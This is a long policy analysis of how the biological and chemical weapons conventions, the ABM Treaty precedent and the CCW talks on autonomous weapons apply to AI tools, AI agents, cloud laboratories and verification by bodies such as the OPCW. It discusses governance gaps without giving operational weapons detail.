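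The legal position would change if the government learned that a foreign weapons programme depended on the service but it did not act. Assistance usually means doing something, so the government could argue that it had not assisted anyone. Its argument would be weaker under its separate duty to prevent such weapons on its territory and under its control, although this weapon is being made abroad. If the government supplied the programme with a customised version, knowing what it was for, it would clearly violate the ban even though the model was not a weapon.

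Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is harder to classify. It resembles publishing a textbook, which helps everyone a little, and a government that merely permits it has not knowingly helped a particular weapon maker. That position would be harder to defend if the model were specialised and the government had good evidence of which weapon makers were waiting for it.

States can control such transfers without deciding that they count as assistance. The 2011 conference called for national export controls that authorise transfers relevant to the biological convention only when the intended use is lawful. SIPRI's *Preventing biological weapons proliferation* (2026) reports that the volume of transfers covered by states' export controls has grown, particularly for controlled software and technology. National law can therefore apply to a tool that falls outside the convention's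 definition of a weapon.

### An AI agent that orders laboratory work

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as finding suppliers and placing orders, without a person approving each one. The scientists in Trieste had already discussed laboratory robots that carry out an AI system's commands. An agent connected to a laboratory with such robots could take a user's request and have somebody else's machines do the physical work.

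The conventions do not distinguish between an order placed by a person and one placed by software. The relevant purpose is that of whoever is using the AI agent. If a state uses an AI agent to buy the ingredients of a nerve agent, the ingredients are precursors, and therefore chemical weapons, as soon as they arrive. In biology, DNA made for a pathogen could count as a component of that pathogen once it is delivered. Until something arrives, the state has acquired nothing, so an accuser would have to argue that placing the order was part of developing a weapon.

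Suppliers' checks matter more when a private user has the agent. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* says that no enforced regulations effectively screen customers for synthetic biological products. This criticism concerns implementation, since a supplier's failure to check who is buying does not make the buyer's weapon lawful.

Some experts fear that a future superintelligent AI might create a biological weapon independently, according to the news site Common Dreams. Despite its reputation as an intent-based treaty, the biological convention can cover a pathogen that no human planned, because it bans agents that have no peaceful justification. The chemical convention exempts toxic chemicals "intended" for permitted purposes. Read literally, it would not exempt a toxic chemical that nobody intended for anything, but that reading would make an accidental by-product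 a chemical weapon, which the negotiators are unlikely to have wanted.

There would also have to be a state to hold responsible. If an army operates the agent, the agent's acts are presumably the army's, as with any other system the army runs. If a private company operates it, the state has a duty to prohibit and prevent the weapon through its own law.

### AI cyberattacks

Neither convention applies to an AI system that shuts down a power grid, even if the shutdown kills people, because the system does not use a germ or a toxic chemical. Other international law and criminal law apply instead. The same is true of an AI system that steals files from a laboratory, at least until a state uses the files to develop a biological or chemical weapon.

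The exception is an attack that turns somebody else's lawful materials into a weapon. Suppose a state hacks a chemical plant to send chlorine over the neighbouring town. Although the owner kept the chlorine for peaceful purposes, the attacker intends to poison people with it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans use as well as possession. The attacker could argue that it never held the chlorine, but this rather technical defence should fail if its aim was to poison the town. If the hackers wanted only to stop production and the leak was an accident, they did not use chlorine as a weapon.

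A similar attack on a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens would be harder to bring under the biological convention. The argument that its text already bans use depends on the user first possessing the weapon, but a hacker could release a pathogen without possessing it. An accuser would therefore need the additional understanding on use from 1996, which the 2011 conference extended to use by states parties "in any way and under any circumstances". In both cases, it makes no legal difference whether a person or an AI system did the hacking.

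### Whether the existing bans are enough

Bijl and two colleagues argue that redefining biological weapons would solve nothing. Their paper, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in November 2025, says Article I already applies to AI-designed pathogens and automated laboratories because its ban is based on purpose rather than technology. They include large language models, the kind behind chatbots, because the resulting threats still involve biological agents. The three work at the Dutch food safety authority and the Charité hospital in Berlin.

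The argument holds for the products but is less convincing for language models, because a language model does not itself use a biological agent. A person who follows its advice might, and the convention would cover what that person made if a state was behind it, but that does not mean the convention covers the model.

Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that the convention is weak because intent is difficult to prove and there is no verification. They propose rating laboratories on four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Each would be scored from Tier 1, the safest, to Tier 4, and the average could determine whether a laboratory faces a formal investigation. The scheme would not require an amendment, and it would let investigators act on evidence such as unexplained stocks of a dangerous agent without first proving intent. This is closer to the convention's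 wording than the label "intent-based" implies, since the test in Article I is whether a stock has a justification.

Averaging the tier scores is a mistake because good scores in other categories can hide a high technical risk. A laboratory with a Tier 4 score for technical risk and Tier 1 scores for everything else would average 1.75, better than the Tier 2 rating for research that is likely to be peaceful. A competent weapons programme could well have excellent safety committees. The scheme also rates only places where people handle biological materials, so it would not rate a company that trained a pathogen-design model in an ordinary office.

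Critics of the chemical convention tend to describe practical problems as holes in the ban. For example, a Modern Diplomacy article warns about chemicals beyond the treaty's scope, but accepts that Article I would cover any use of AI to pursue prohibited goals. Its main objection is that people can design molecules on a computer anywhere, without declarations or inspections. It quotes Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, who told a conference in 2024 that the *implementation* of the convention must adapt to AI. The article itself calls for the convention to govern the design tools too, which would be a new obligation.

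The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a production facility excludes facilities with a capacity of less than one tonne. CISS, a research institute in Islamabad, calls the convention static and objects that AI would help weapon makers stay below this limit. A small automated laboratory could therefore escape the definition and the duties attached to it, but the poison it made would still be a chemical weapon.

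The reaction to the AI-designed viruses was mostly about oversight. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote in *Science* that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not" (quoted by Common Dreams). Hanke told Zimmer that there was a "huge disconnect" between the science and the guardrails. Both complaints would hold even if any finished biological weapon were illegal. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that Filippa Lentzos, a biological weapons specialist, similarly sees the challenge as connecting existing governance to digital design.

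The critics have a good argument for new rules on tools. Neither convention directly forbids private individuals from training or publishing a model meant for designing weapons, and states don't have to declare such models. Better implementation of the current bans could catch some people who use these models to make weapons, but a treaty obligation covering the models themselves would need new text.

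Some of the proposed rules would not need a treaty. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a framework for protecting the small share of biological data that would most increase the potential for misuse, such as data linking a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, while leaving most biological data open. The framework covers the data behind specialised biological models. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote it, told Axios that off-the-shelf chatbots were not the concern. A government could write such a rule into its own law without waiting for other states parties to agree.

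## Detecting and enforcing against AI-assisted weapons work

An army laboratory that uses AI to design a nerve agent, and then makes a few grams of it, has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the OPCW would probably not find out. Its routine inspections focus on listed chemicals and large quantities, and the new agent might well be unlisted and would exist only in grams. A laboratory that did the same with a pathogen would be even less likely to be caught, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. National governments that have passed the necessary laws can examine laboratories and AI companies much more closely than either treaty provides for.

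### What inspectors can see

OPCW inspectors made 200 visits to industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025, according to *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), a speech by the organisation's then head, Fernando Arias. Inspectors look beyond the treaty's schedules of chemicals, since 130 of the visits were to plants that make unlisted ones. But those plants are large factories that governments have declared. Arias planned 210 visits for 2026 and warned that travel costs and poor security might prevent some of them.

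Syria shows how much a government can hide even from inspectors who already suspect it. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile. The OPCW has since identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations, and 19 were still open in March 2026, more than a year after the Assad government fell. In August 2025, experts from Assad's weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors could not safely go there until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. The new government opened an investigation.

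The tip about the cylinders came from people who had worked in the programme. A programme that used AI and robots in place of some chemists would have fewer people who might give such a tip.

Other investigations start with a victim. On 14 February 2026, five European governments told Arias that they had found epibatidine in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, who had died two years earlier. Epibatidine is more toxic than VX, a nerve agent in Schedule 1, but chemists have made it since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. Arias replied within 16 days, on 2 March, that the Convention covered such a poisoning, but the evidence, which came from national laboratories, had taken about two years.

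The OPCW's staff often need permission to act, even on a credible suspicion. Arias told the Council that they had no authority to investigate alleged chemical attacks in Sudan on their own initiative. The OPCW has had a standing mandate since 2018 to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria, but elsewhere its member states must decide case by case whether to authorize this. If someone used an AI-designed poison in another country, the OPCW could help identify the chemical long before it had permission to say who used it.

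### The working group on AI

Arias announced in July 2024 that the OPCW would set up a temporary working group on AI under its Scientific Advisory Board. The group worked throughout 2025 and produced its report in March 2026. Its 15 members came from 14 states parties and included board members, academics, and people from technology and chemical companies. According to the OPCW report, the European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the three full meetings. This is fairly broad support for an arms control project at the moment.

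Arias asked the group how AI affects the Convention's aims, and what risks and opportunities it creates for carrying the Convention out. The members split into four subgroups. The first studied automated laboratories and AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. The second studied data quality and protection. The third studied software that predicts a chemical's properties or combines readings from several sensors, and the fourth studied simulation and training. The whole group then adopted 16 recommendations by consensus.

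| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1. Keep tracking AI now that the group's mandate has ended. 2. Track automated laboratories and run exercises on how people really use them. |
| Outreach | 3. Work with UN bodies, AI safety initiatives and others. 4. Keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, especially those that do not check their users. 5. Form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals. 6. Draw up indicators of AI misuse for national authorities. |
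| Verification | 7. Build an AI system to process declarations. 8. Look for other uses in verification, such as spotting anomalies. 9. Test AI models that detect and identify chemicals. |
| Staff and training | 10. Hire AI specialists. 11. Train inspectors with virtual-reality tools. 12. Simulate chemical plants and accidents. 13. Build a secure internal chatbot. 14. Use AI to map unknown chemicals that resemble known agents, and new ways of making them. |
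| Help for states | 15. Teach states about AI's uses and misuses. 16. Pair states that are advanced in AI with states that are not. |

All of these are changes in practice, and none involves amending the Convention or adding a chemical to the schedules. The group's 15 experts were not tasked with assessing the treaty's text, so their work does not show that the text is adequate. Hotchkiss and Mousannif, the board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, describe the analysis in their slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, as purely scientific and technical, and leave political considerations to the Director-General and states parties. The group also accepted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thought the organisation could contribute to certification standards for AI tools used in chemistry.

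### Unlisted chemicals and remote laboratories

Chemists could make thousands of variants of the known chemical warfare agents. The working group believes that some may be just as lethal but fall outside current controls, and that AI could also find ways to make known agents from unlisted ingredients. Its fourteenth recommendation is that the OPCW search for these gaps first.

This is sensible, but a successful search would produce a catalogue of possible weapons and ways to make them. Hackers often target the OPCW, and Arias reported that it had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in about five months. The organisation keeps its most sensitive data on a network with no outside connection, which helps, but the staff would still have to decide how much to write down. They would also face an awkward choice about what to do with a finding, because adding a new molecule to the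 schedules puts it under monitoring but also reveals to everybody that it works.

The group's warning about expertise mainly concerns planning a synthesis. In the past, a would-be weapon maker needed ingredients, equipment, and years of practice in fixing failed reactions and making larger batches. Software can now suggest routes and conditions that once took an experienced chemist to find, but it does not supply the ingredients, and its plans may fail in the lab.

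Remote laboratories could remove some of those remaining obstacles. A cloud laboratory is a company that runs robotic equipment for customers who send instructions over the internet. The group cites Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who counted 15 organisations offering such services. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system also chooses each new experiment based on the results of the last. A customer who combined these services with design software could in principle invent a molecule and have it made without buying any chemicals or equipment. A government that monitors purchases would see only the laboratory's ordinary bulk orders.

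Moving chemistry into cloud laboratories could make private misuse easier to catch, provided that the companies running them check their customers and keep proper logs. Those logs would show what each customer requested, a record that outsiders don't have for a chemist working in a garage. The move would do little about a state programme, which can build its own robotic laboratory.

The group also wants the OPCW to draw up warning signs for national authorities. Its first suggestions include unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new precursors with no clear commercial reason. A drug company in a hurry might show several of these signs, so they can only be grounds for asking questions. They also depend on somebody being able to see the queries, and the group notes that people can run some synthesis-planning tools on their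 own computers, where no company keeps a log.

### How governments have responded

In March 2026 Arias called the group's report relevant and up to date and asked states to use it as a basis for discussion. He did not endorse it, because the Scientific Advisory Board had not yet adopted it. The board was next due to meet from 5 to 8 May 2026 (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025). The previous year, the OPCW (2025) published the Director-General's formal response within about two months of the board's April session. Neither Arias nor Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded him in July 2026, appears to have published a formal response to the AI report.

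Governments gave their first reactions at the same Council session. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, welcomed the 16 recommendations and the creation of an AI adviser post, and looked forward to concrete steps. Attas (2026), in *Statement of the European Union*, wanted experts to monitor AI continuously, with contributions from civil society, and offered more money.

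India (2026) was more cautious. It only took note of the recommendations and wanted states to consult one another before the OPCW carried them out. It asked what they would cost and how they would change the organisation's priorities, which are fair questions about a plan that includes specialist staff, a chatbot and virtual-reality training. It also insisted that people keep control of any AI used in verification.

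AI came up only briefly at the annual Conference in November 2026. In a speech published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain named AI among the technologies putting pressure on the ban and said AI could also help with verification. The agenda that TASS reported covered the budget, elections and peaceful cooperation, with no separate item on AI. A month earlier, Britain had told the Executive Council that states should update verification in light of new technology, including through the 2028 review conference, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

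American officials have put more emphasis on industry. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an acting Pentagon official, told a conference that advanced AI, automated chemistry and drones were rapidly lowering the barriers to chemical weapons, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. She said her team's highest priority was working with industry partners. None of these governments proposed new treaty text on AI.

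### How treaty duties reach companies

Both conventions bind only states, so they reach companies and individuals through national law. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires states to prohibit and prevent biological weapons but leaves the means to each government. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific. It requires states to make it a crime for anyone on their territory to do what the Convention forbids to states, and to extend that law to their own citizens abroad. States must also help one another with legal cases and set up a national authority to liaise with the OPCW. Arias told the Council that these duties include being able to investigate alleged attacks on their own territory, and he called national implementation states' most effective preventive measure.

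UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also covers countries that have joined neither treaty. It binds every UN member to pass and enforce laws against private individuals and groups who make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against anyone who assists or pays for the attempt. It also requires export and border controls.

Deliberate help is the easiest case. If an engineer adapts an AI model for a group that wants a nerve agent, the engineer's country should already have a law against it, and ordinary criminal rules on accomplices may be enough. A legislator would mainly need to check that the national law counts software and advice as "assistance", and that prosecutors can act before anyone has made the nerve agent.

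It is much less clear what a state must do about a company that gives dangerous help without knowing who has asked for it. The working group listed measures that vendors of chemistry tools could adopt: checking who their users are and why they want access, blocking requests for banned or especially hazardous chemicals, and testing a model before release for abilities that would help with a serious attack. A government could make all of these compulsory as part of its duty to prevent weapons, without amending a treaty. But neither convention lists them, so another government could decide that its criminal law was enough and still claim to have met its obligations.

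Strict rules are easier to justify for laboratories than for AI developers. Most people who ask a model about chemistry are students or researchers, and wrongly refusing them hinders legitimate work. A laboratory gets far fewer orders than a model gets questions. If its robots make a nerve agent, the company has physically produced the weapon, even if only the customer knew what it was for. Licensing such companies and requiring them to check customers, screen orders and keep records would also catch people who had designed their molecule on a private computer.

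The customer, the AI company and the robotic laboratory may each be in a different country. Each government then has authority over only part of the scheme, and the customer can pick a laboratory in whichever country has the weakest rules. Export controls could fill some of the gap, but the working group cites Kolja Brockmann and colleagues at SIPRI, who point out that cloud laboratories may transfer both physical materials and intangible technology, with much of the activity passing through a web page.

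Resolution 1540 applies to technology that people could use to design a weapon, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a government has put it on its own control list. So although the two conventions ban weapons by purpose, an AI tool may escape export controls until an official adds it to a list.

### Using AI to look for violations

The working group's most practical proposal concerns paperwork. Roughly 90 states send declarations to the OPCW, in six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff have to type in the non-standard ones by hand, and decades of older files exist only on paper or as poor scans. As a result, the OPCW cannot easily search its records for anomalies.

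The group wants an AI system to turn the declarations into text, extract the figures and store them in a searchable database. It looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and has started building similar tools. The agency keeps each document exactly as the state submitted it, so that software does not correct an error before an inspector sees it, and it leaves every important decision to people. The group recommends that the OPCW adopt both rules and begin with a small pilot.

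Such a system could detect that one country had declared exporting more of a scheduled chemical than the buyer had declared importing. The discrepancy might come from a diverted shipment or a typing error, and either would be worth knowing about. The system could not detect the army laboratory's few grams of unlisted nerve agent, because they do not appear in any declaration.

The OPCW can look beyond declarations to some extent. In 2025 it introduced an AI-supported platform that scans scientific papers, patents and news, mainly to find technology that might be useful to inspectors. The working group suggests that AI could also study satellite images and help sensors on drones to recognise chemicals. These tools would be most useful once inspectors knew which site to examine, because satellite images would show very little of a small laboratory inside an ordinary building.

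The United States has proposed a more ambitious use of AI for biological weapons, where states are not required to submit declarations. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Such a system could compare states' voluntary reports with research papers, trade records and unusual disease outbreaks, and might well detect things that human analysts miss.

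Even a very accurate program for detecting weapons work would flag mostly innocent laboratories, because so few laboratories do such work. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories are capable of weapons work and two of them are doing it. A program that caught 90 per cent of the guilty laboratories and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the innocent ones would flag about 100 innocent laboratories and, on average, fewer than two guilty ones.

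Narrowing the search from 10,000 laboratories to about 100 is a great improvement, but somebody would still have to visit those 100 and ask what they were doing. The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to do so, and the United States has questioned making verification legally binding. A government that found its vaccine institute on the list would also want to know how the program had reached its conclusion, and if one country had built the program, a rival would have an easy excuse to reject the result.

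### When permitted uses blur the ban

A state can also weaken a ban by doing questionable work openly and describing it as a permitted purpose. Ghionis (2025) called this danger "creeping legitimisation", meaning that some uses of AI could gradually make normal what the Convention was meant to rule out. He raised it at the OPCW's annual Conference in November 2025, in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, a statement for the Harvard Sussex Program, which studies chemical and biological weapons policy.

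Ghionis gave no examples, but defensive research is a plausible one. The OPCW's advisers now recommend using AI to map unknown agents. If dozens of defence ministries did the same, each could truthfully say that it was preparing to defend against an attack while building up a collection of designs for new poisons. Inspectors could not test that claim by checking quantities until somebody made one of the molecules.

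A company might also use AI to look for a sedative that police could spray safely into a crowd, and present it as an answer to the safety problem behind the 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs. That would give governments a respectable law enforcement reason to develop incapacitating aerosols, which an army could find useful too.

Ghionis named three other concerns. AI might make chemical weapons look more useful, for instance by making them more precise or easier to deny. It might create ways around existing controls. And its apparent potential might lead states and armed groups to reconsider whether a chemical weapons capability is worth having. He also wanted governments to look beyond the laboratory at how AI could affect radicalisation, attack planning and the use of disinformation to hide who was responsible, none of which an inspector would detect by checking precursor stocks.

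Ghionis made the modest request that states give the OPCW voluntary funds for a programme in which its staff and civil society would work together on specific technical questions about AI. AiXist (2025), a civil society consortium concerned with AI and existential risk, listed earlier efforts of this sort in its statement, including a 2024 meeting between the OPCW and companies such as IBM and Google DeepMind. His programme would depend on voluntary funding from governments, some of which already pay the OPCW late. In 2025 overdue contributions forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its working capital fund.

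## Weapons treaties defined by technology

Inspectors might prefer a treaty that names the equipment it bans, because it can be hard to prove what a chemical is for. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of this kind in 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, to limit defences against nuclear missiles. In 1985, American officials claimed that it allowed them to test lasers in space. A different problem has arisen with autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person approving each strike. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deals with one type of weapon at a time, and after more than a decade of talks it still has no rules for autonomous weapons.

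### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty kept both superpowers open to retaliation, so that neither would gain by striking first. The Federation of American Scientists' text, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, limits each side to two defended areas, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles in each. The two sides later reduced the limit to one area.

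Article II describes an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles, or parts of them, in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. This list could merely describe the systems of 1972, in which case anything able to counter a strategic missile in flight is an ABM system. It could also be part of the definition, which would limit the term to systems made up of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

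Article V of the ABM Treaty forbids both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land. It therefore bans a laser on a satellite if the laser counts as an ABM system.

The negotiators knew that new technology was coming. On the day of signing, the heads of the two delegations initialled a set of agreed statements, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Agreed Statement D deals with future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", whose components could substitute for missiles, launchers or radars. A laser that burns through a missile is one example. If anyone created such a system, specific limits on it would be "subject to discussion" and then to agreement under the treaty's amendment article.

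Other parts of the treaty were much more exact. The negotiators defined a radar's potential as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, and they limited most large phased-array radars to a potential of three million. A radar that emitted an average of 30 kilowatts through a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. But the rule exempted radars used for tracking objects in space or checking compliance, so even this numerical limit partly depended on what a radar was for.

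### The 1985 dispute over lasers

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which later studied lasers and particle beams, some of them in orbit. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the legal argument. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* printed the disputed clauses that month.

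Sofaer's version became known as the broad reading because it gave the United States more freedom. He treated the list in Article II as part of the definition. In his view, Article V did not apply to a laser, because a laser is not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar, and the negotiators wrote Agreed Statement D because the treaty did not cover future technology. The statement also mentions limits only for new systems that have been "created", which seems to assume that the parties may develop and test them. Sofaer added that, according to the secret negotiating record, the Soviet side had never accepted a ban on future technology.

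The older, narrow reading of the ABM Treaty relied on the word "currently" in the treaty's definition of an ABM system. On this reading, an ABM system was anything that countered strategic missiles, and its components could change over time. A laser in orbit was therefore a space-based ABM system, and Article V banned its development and testing. Agreed Statement D still had a purpose because Article V does not cover fixed land-based lasers. The two sides could develop and test those at agreed ranges, but the statement confirmed that they could not deploy them without further agreement.

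| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research on lasers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developing and testing a fixed laser on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developing and testing a laser in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser in space | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty | Only after the parties agree on limits |

The narrow reading fits the text better. Agreed Statement D calls the future inventions "ABM systems", which would make no sense if an ABM system could only consist of missiles, launchers and radars. Its stated aim is to ensure that the parties keep their existing promise not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III allows. That promise must already apply to the new systems, or the statement could not help anyone keep it. Supporters of the broad reading can fairly ask why the drafters included a list at all if function was enough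 to define an ABM system.

The Senate had approved the treaty in August 1972, and many senators objected that the administration was changing what they had approved. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record and argued in March 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading to the Senate. Later that year Congress placed limits on the programme's budget that effectively ruled out tests allowed only under the broad reading. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it added a condition that the United States must interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time.

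No court ruled on the dispute. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but kept its tests within the narrow one, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after giving the six months' notice that Article XV required. It withdrew because it wanted to defend the whole country, mainly with interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Both readings plainly banned such a defense, so the treaty did not end because of new technology.

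The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature about six weeks before the ABM Treaty, leaves less room for such a dispute because it covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". A similar phrase in Article II of the ABM Treaty, such as "whatever its components", would probably have prevented the argument of 1985. The drafters defined the weapon by its function but then listed components, and the word "currently" did not make clear how the list affected the definition.

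### One protocol for each weapon

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols contain the prohibitions. They cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Each of the 128 parties can choose which protocols to join, but adding a new one requires consensus.

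The 1995 blinding laser protocol shows how well this method can work. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. States agreed on it before any army had made such lasers a normal part of its arsenal. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a laser's combat functions, which avoids the weakness of the 1899 declaration on gas projectiles, which applied only if spreading gas was a projectile's "sole object".

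The protocol on blinding lasers does not cover autonomous weapons. A drone that finds and shoots a soldier by itself uses no laser and does not blind, so it meets neither part of the definition, and no reasonable interpretation of "laser" could include it. If the drone carried a blinding laser, the protocol would apply, but only because of the laser. States could in theory amend the protocol to cover autonomy, but they would have to negotiate the same rules as for a new protocol.

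### Identify, select and engage

Parties to the convention have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In the last three years, a group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on the elements of a possible instrument. The group adopted its report by consensus at the start of September 2026.

The report includes a definition, which diplomats cautiously call a "characterization". GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft the expert group was using that December, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The version the group settled on in September uses the words "is capable of". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained the wording just before its adoption.

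The three verbs describe the stages of an attack. A weapon identifies a target when it recognises something it may attack, selects the target when it chooses to attack it, and engages the target when it attacks. The definition excludes a drone if a person flies it by remote control, picks the target and fires, even if AI keeps the drone steady in the wind. It covers a drone that an operator sends to spend an hour over a valley and destroy any tank it finds. The December draft expressly provided that a weapon is not excluded just because an operator sets its parameters.

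A harder case falls between these two. Suppose a commander picks out one formation of tanks and sends a drone to attack it. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people running the attack have chosen themselves, so this drone appears to be outside the definition. A whole class of targets, such as all tanks, does not count as a specific group. In practice, whether a drone meets the definition may depend heavily on how specific the commander's instructions are.

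The verb "identify" could also affect what the definition covers. An ordinary pressure mine explodes under whatever steps on it, without recognising anything, so it arguably fails the first stage. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates spent part of their September 2025 session on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s wording for these functions.

This is a functional test, so it should remain applicable longer than a list of components. It does not mention AI, and Anews points out that some autonomous weapons do not use any. A weapon with a new kind of sensor or software would still meet the test if it performed the three functions. But the test differs from the general purpose criterion because it depends on what a weapon can do. In den Bosch recorded that the group had considered definitions based on design purpose or primary function and had not adopted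 them. A naval gun with an automatic mode would therefore count even if its crew normally fired it manually.

Under a capability test, an accuser does not have to prove what an army intended. But a software update could make a remotely controlled drone autonomous without changing anything an inspector could see from outside. The experts had not agreed on when states should review such modifications. The American and French delegates both listed this as unfinished work at a preparatory meeting later in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

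#### What the experts removed

Delegations agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons but not on a ban on possessing them. The December draft would have had states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law. In den Bosch deleted that paragraph on 3 September. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", and that "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deleted paragraph was the closest the text came to banning possession, as the biological and chemical conventions do for the weapons they cover.

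The December draft affirmed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies "regardless of the technology used". By September, In den Bosch had also deleted the reference to technology. He explained that some rules concern specific weapons and do not apply to others. This is correct, and it is why a protocol on lasers does not cover drones.

The final text affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The group removed references to the design and development of weapons, and to how predictable, reliable and explainable they should be.

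### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it had seen no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States has likewise argued that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

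The argument is a serious one because it resembles the case for the general purpose criterion. The laws of war forbid attacks that target civilians, cannot distinguish them from soldiers, or are expected to cause them excessive harm. These rules apply to any weapon, including weapons nobody had thought of when states agreed to the rules. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* calls the full application of existing law the central principle of the expert group's work, so supporters of a new treaty also accept that existing law applies in full.

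States can also apply these rules before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous drone that could not tell a soldier from a farmer would already fail this review, with no new protocol needed.

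Existing law therefore prohibits the worst uses of autonomous weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I adds national regulation, but each government reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result, so no outside body monitors its decisions. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though the American military reviews new weapons under its own rules. Türkiye stated for the record in September that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations, and that the expert group's text did not add to them.

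The ICRC objects that autonomy creates risks the general rules do not address precisely enough. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army briefly uses to move troops. The bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon reaches it. A warship or tank does not change in this way. The ICRC therefore wants a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

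The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The laws of war protect wounded or surrendering soldiers, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of breaking those laws. It adds that police forces might adopt such weapons, which would raise questions under human rights law.

Both proposals would go further than current law, so a state cannot answer them just by saying that current law applies. The blinding laser protocol is a useful precedent. In 1995 the laws of war already forbade weapons that caused unnecessary suffering, but governments could disagree about whether blinding a soldier was worse than killing him. The protocol settled that question for the states that joined it. A specific rule about machines that target people could settle the matter in the same way, although armies would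 give up more, because many of them want autonomous weapons and few had planned to rely on blinding lasers.

### The November 2026 review conference

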